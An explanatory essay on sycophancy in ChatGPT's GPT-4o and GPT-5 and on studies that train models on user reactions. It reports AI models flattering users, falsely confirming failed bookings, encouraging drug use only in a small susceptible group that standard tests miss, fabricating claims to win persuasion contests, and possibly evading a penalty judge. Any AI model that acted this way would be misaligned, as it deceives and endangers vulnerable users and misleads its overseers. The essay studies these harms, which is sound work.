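Users' complaints had therefore protected only against the most blatant flattery. GG caused no outcry when it came out in March, although Altman and other executives began to receive puzzling emails that month from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these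 cases, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the conversation caused it.

### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional ideas. The charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

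Many users liked GPT-5 less than GPT-4o. They called the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. According to #keep4o, a campaign by GPT-4o users, OpenAI withdrew the older model when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August and had to restore it within 48 hours.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". This is a sensible way to accommodate different tastes, but a user who likes flattery can choose more of it.

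Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo of 1 December, less than eight months after the rollback, in which Altman told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that he wanted to do this through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings like those behind HH. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* reports that the memo also said OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena", the voting site now called Arena. OpenAI's chief executive was therefore asking for more training on people's reactions and a higher rank on a site that measures them.

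This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach, and a sycophancy test that stays out of the training reward can catch a model that pleases people in the wrong way. Schechner and colleagues write that the approach had significantly increased the number of daily users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards. But ChatGPT still missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

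OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day, and put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the number is about 800,000. Both are poor estimates of how many people preferred the older model, because users had to select it themselves.

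In a #keep4o press release, the campaigners reject the description of GPT-4o as "excessively flattering" and say they relied on it for professional, creative and clinical purposes. Their view deserves some weight, because feeling understood may be part of what a lonely person wants from a conversation, in which case warmth is part of the quality of a response rather than just its appeal. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also sincerely rated the sycophantic advice as better, so we can't tell from users' sincerity whether GPT-4o was good for them.

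### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that Raine call a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI began releasing HH, so the case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the case is to go before a jury.

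Other families have also sued. Their cases have reached a court in San Francisco, where, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families are learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Many of the private suits in California are now coordinated in a single proceeding.

State governments have focused more directly on why a company might want a sycophantic model. On 14 October 2026 eight states filed separate but largely identical suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI advertised unsafe products as safe. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

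These are allegations, and the April episode supports only part of them. OpenAI did choose a sycophantic model partly because people returned to it more often. But the published accounts don't show that anyone at the company wanted the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew HH within days, although the episode somewhat damaged its reputation. A developer can produce a flattering model unintentionally by rewarding what users like. In laboratory experiments with simulated thumbs-ups, models have also become flattering, even though no business motive was involved.

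### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, OpenAI says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks how often they return, and defends this on the grounds that people come back to a product they find useful.

The argument has some merit. A return visit takes more effort than a thumbs-up, and users could go to a competitor instead. Return visits also come later, when users have had time to discover mistakes. Someone whose program crashed or recipe failed may not come back. Time spent is a worse measure because an answer that solves a problem quickly shortens the visit.

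But the delay only helps if users find out that an answer was bad. A programmer usually finds out within minutes. A person who decides not to apologise to a friend after talking to ChatGPT may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. People can also return because the first answer didn't work, or out of habit.

HH is itself a counterexample, since users were more likely to return to it daily. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people who had received worse advice by the forum's standard were 13% more willing to return. GPT-5 may be another counterexample, since experts judged it safer while Turley complained that it wasn't connecting with users. That comparison is less clear, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways and Google's models were improving at the same time.

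A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also gives some reason to doubt that frequent visits are a reliable sign of benefit. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study can't show whether heavy use caused this, since lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

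A better test would vary accuracy and flattery separately. OpenAI could make three variants of its current model, one more accurate, one less flattering and one that is both, and randomly assign users to the four versions. No user would get more flattery than they do now. If return visits rise with accuracy and don't fall when flattery is reduced, OpenAI's argument holds. If they fall when only flattery is reduced, return visits partly measure appeal, and the experiment would show how much.

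OpenAI should split the results by task, because return visits are probably a better measure for coding than for personal advice. It would also need to ask users some weeks later whether they had acted on the advice and how it turned out. Asking only whether they were satisfied would again measure their reactions.

Some of the evidence may already exist. OpenAI could take conversations from the A/B test of HH and have people who don't know which version wrote each answer check them for accuracy and sycophancy. This would help show whether the version that brought more users back had also given them better answers. Outsiders may eventually see such records. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), demands documents on both sycophancy and user retention.

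## Experiments that train AI systems on the reactions of users and audiences

OpenAI mixed users' thumbs-up ratings with several other rewards in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the model's flattery came from the ratings. Researchers can get a clearer answer by making an audience's reaction the main reward and seeing what a model learns. Most simulate the audience, because training on real people is slow and sometimes dangerous. But two companies have reported results from live products, and one research group has measured changes in the opinions of tens of thousands of people.

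### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model. In each round, the model replied to simulated users. Another language model rated the replies and, in longer conversations, wrote the users' further messages. The best-rated conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimisation then adjusted the model's weights to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down ones less likely. The cycle repeated with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

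Unlike direct preference optimisation, this algorithm can learn from single rated replies, which is what companies get from thumbs buttons.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user badly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Report a successful booking, or put the user off the trip |
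| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model behaved well at first, apart from some bad advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Nobody told it to manipulate anyone, and new behaviour could arise only through random variation in its replies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

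The booking task most clearly separates users' reactions from the quality of the replies, because the booking tool always returned an error and no booking succeeded. Simulated users tended to give lower ratings to replies that honestly reported the error. Ratings rose as the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to question the trip (for example, by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or to keep requesting details as if nothing had gone wrong.

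### A susceptible 2%

Williams and colleagues doubted that every real user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so they repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them, and their background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sensible advice, and their descriptions contained hints that they were independent.

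Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else appropriately. This also happened when no user was described as gullible, because other differences between the descriptions worked as cues.

A small minority can have this effect because training rewards each conversation separately. Susceptible users give a thumbs-up to encouragement and the rest give one to sensible advice, so a model that can distinguish the two groups gets the highest score by treating them differently. A smaller minority gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but does not change which reply its members rate higher. Williams and colleagues point out that paid graders are harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the particular grader who will judge its answer.

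This behaviour is also easy to miss. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will find about two with susceptible users on average and has a 13% chance of finding none.

### Why tests and safety training missed it

Standard tests did little to reveal the models' harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two published sycophancy tests and one for toxic language. The models often scored no worse than before training, even when all the simulated users in training had been susceptible. When only 2% had been, the scores showed no difference from before training. The test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular signal, although no attacker had planted this one.

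The researchers also tried adding examples from two public safety datasets to each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer who relied on those scores would have believed the safety training had worked.

Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before they could serve as thumbs-up examples. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model could still become harmful by learning from the borderline ones that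 remained.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason privately before replying, which it hadn't done during training, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as being for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about the model's intentions, but better evidence that a kindly explanation doesn't make the advice safe.

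### How realistic are the simulated users?

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined what simulated users would reward, so the experiment can show what a model learns if such users exist, but not how common they are. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who take the harmful step have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly.

The booking setting is more believable. A traveller who can't see that a booking has failed may thank the chatbot for saying it succeeded. The traveller would soon find out, though, and the company could check its own records. The danger is greatest if a company trains on immediate ratings and never checks them against whether the bookings went through.

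For therapy talk, the result with a 2% minority means the assumption only has to hold for a small share of users. Some users plausibly would reward unwise validation, since real people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated advice more highly on average when it took their side. But people who want support in a quarrel wouldn't necessarily reward encouragement to take drugs. The cues were also unusually easy to find, because each user came with a written description. A real chatbot would have to infer them from the conversation or its memory of earlier ones, and few users rate replies at all.

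Williams and colleagues didn't test on real users because that would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They tried longer conversations of up to ten turns, expecting manipulation to get worse, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

### Hearts and return visits

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, had used engagement as a reward well before this. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that picked one of four possible replies. When it picked replies likely to keep the conversation going, conversations became 23.6% longer and the share of new users active on day 30 rose by 12.1%. When it picked replies that users were unlikely to ask the chatbot to redo, conversations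 grew by only 3.6%, but the day-30 share rose by 24.7%. Combining the two aims raised that share by 30.3%. The version that produced the longest conversations was the least effective of the three at bringing people back. Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal and didn't measure quality, so their results don't show whether the replies were good or whether users benefited from returning.

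Meta later trained a model on real users' reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies with and without hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Hearts are rare, so the larger increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

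The model's average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 without the heart reward to 1.46 with the smaller weight and 1.28 with the larger one. If these scores work like strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula, the version without the heart reward would win about 56% of comparisons with the version trained with the larger weight. The helpfulness score predicts what paid annotators prefer, so the drop shows that users and annotators reward different things, but it does not show that the answers became less accurate.

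Training on hearts mainly made the model's tone more cheerful, but it also taught the model to end conversations. People often leave a heart when they are finished, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished.

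Han and colleagues found that the heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. They don't report manipulation like that in Williams and colleagues' experiment, but they also don't describe looking for it among susceptible users. The share of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts rose slightly, from 11.4% to about 13%. The heart reward had the greatest effect in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's vulnerability might matter most.

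### Winning customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that compete for an audience. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different backgrounds, who each read two messages and chose one.

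El and Zou fine-tuned models in two ways. One method trained a model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience members' comments. They then used GPT-4o to check each message against its source. The table gives the results for text feedback. False content means misrepresentation of the product in the sales contest and disinformation in the other two.

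| Contest | Model | Win rate against untrained version | False content before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article's figure was at least 78. Both models had been instructed to remain truthful.

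El and Zou's abstract pairs some gains with harms that came from different models or training methods. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the sales gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is correctly paired with a 7.5-point gain, but it represents a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

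Some of these changes may be due to chance. If each percentage comes from one message for each of the 1,024 test items, only Qwen's increase on social media is clearly too large to be chance. Llama's decrease on social media is borderline, and chance could easily have produced the changes in sales and elections. El and Zou also measured populist language in elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media. Harmful content increased in nine of their ten comparisons, and that consistency is better evidence than most of the individual figures.

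Llama's results on social media are an exception because it won more readers while producing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches are a different kind of exception because they became slightly more deceptive on average but barely won more customers. The reward therefore didn't require dishonesty, but it didn't prevent it either, because the simulated audience judged only the messages and had no source to check them against.

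In one check, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly as often as the simulated customers had. This supports using the simulation to predict which pitch people will choose, but only for one model in one contest.

### Changing real people's political opinions

In the largest experiment of this sort, which used real conversations, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The experiment covered 707 issues and 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers estimated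 each model's effect by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

A good argument should sometimes change people's minds, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation. Most of the issues also have no correct answer. The researchers therefore measured quality separately, by the accuracy of the models' claims. A language model with web search checked 466,769 of these claims, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

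To make AI models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they used it to select the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. They also fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

| Change | Effect on opinion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
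|---|---|---|
| Reward model choosing replies, Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Ten times more computing power, same later training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

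The reward model made the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It raised the persuasive effect of commercial models by only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

The largest fall in accuracy came from OpenAI's own updates to GPT-4o. The newer version dates from 27 March 2025, so it is probably GG, the update that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. The researchers couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, so this comparison doesn't show that users' ratings caused the fall.

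Models changed people's opinions most when the prompt told them to concentrate on facts and evidence, with an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to use facts made some models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims made by the March version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

### Are false claims more persuasive?

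The explanation seems to be the number of claims the models made. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. When they tried to supply many claims, they got more of them wrong. After Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones showed no extra persuasive effect. Telling a model to fabricate information also did not make it more persuasive, as the table shows.

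The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. A typical conversation in the experiment contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. They therefore contained over three times as many accurate claims as a typical conversation and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

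Falsehood was therefore a side effect of persuasion in this experiment, and a model could be both persuasive and accurate. Among Llama and Qwen models with the same later training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. But a developer who measured only changes in opinion would have no reason to prefer an accurate model to an inaccurate one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 6,923 people, compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The models moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and writing speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims again predicted persuasion better than the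 number of accurate claims.

Listeners could barely detect the errors. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at just 0.05 with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as likely as accurate ones to make people feel they had learned a lot. Asking users whether a conversation was honest or informative would therefore measure another reaction rather than check accuracy. However, some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

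False claims may matter more when the conclusion is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI models could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to reject them. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. Later corrections also reversed the models' effect on people's beliefs. A persuader can usually find true facts to support either side of an ordinary policy question, but far fewer to support a conspiracy theory.

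### Does persuasion last, or lead to action?

The score people give straight after a conversation exaggerates its lasting effect. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In a 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed people after five to ten months and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The models remained ahead, but a developer who trained on the immediate score would optimise for an effect that mostly fades.

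Opinion change may also be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across models and prompts, the effect on opinions correlated only weakly with the effect on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). Telling models to provide information about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

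These correlations come from only 15 and eight experimental conditions, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. The relationship may be weak because the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition and increased signing mainly among those who had. If a campaign rewarded a model for changing minds, it might get a different model than if it rewarded the model for collecting signatures, and neither score would measure whether the model's claims were true.

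### Rewarding a model for convincing a juror

Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among replies. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to change the weights of two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model acted as a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. Another Qwen model played the juror, and the reward was how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims it made up.

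The smaller model raised the probability of conviction with a stubborn juror from 10% to 59% before training, and from 10% to 96% afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

Logical arguments were associated with larger changes in belief, as were fabrication and pressure on the juror. The reward didn't distinguish honest methods from the others, so training could favour whichever method the model found first. A simulated juror may also be easier to bully or mislead than a real one, and Wei and colleagues didn't test the trained models on people.

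Some of the fabrication looked more like confusion than deliberate deception. As training continued, the models became worse at recognising that their own invented claims weren't in the evidence. Wei and colleagues therefore trained them to detect fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but still used nearly as many dishonest or coercive methods as before. Written guidance about acceptable methods reduced the problem at first, but much of the benefit disappeared with further training.

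Reducing the model's reward for each dishonest or coercive method it used worked better. The average number of these methods per trial fell by more than half, though persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. Starting with honest examples from a stronger model gave a better balance. The smaller model then used 72% fewer such methods and became 31% more persuasive, and the larger one used 61% fewer and became 49% more persuasive.

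The Qwen model that assigned the penalties also counted the violations afterwards, so it is unclear whether the prosecutors became more honest or partly learned to avoid what that model flagged as dishonest. The booking chatbot made a similar change when it replaced false confirmations with discouragement. Independent fact-checkers could settle this by comparing the prosecutors' arguments with the evidence list.
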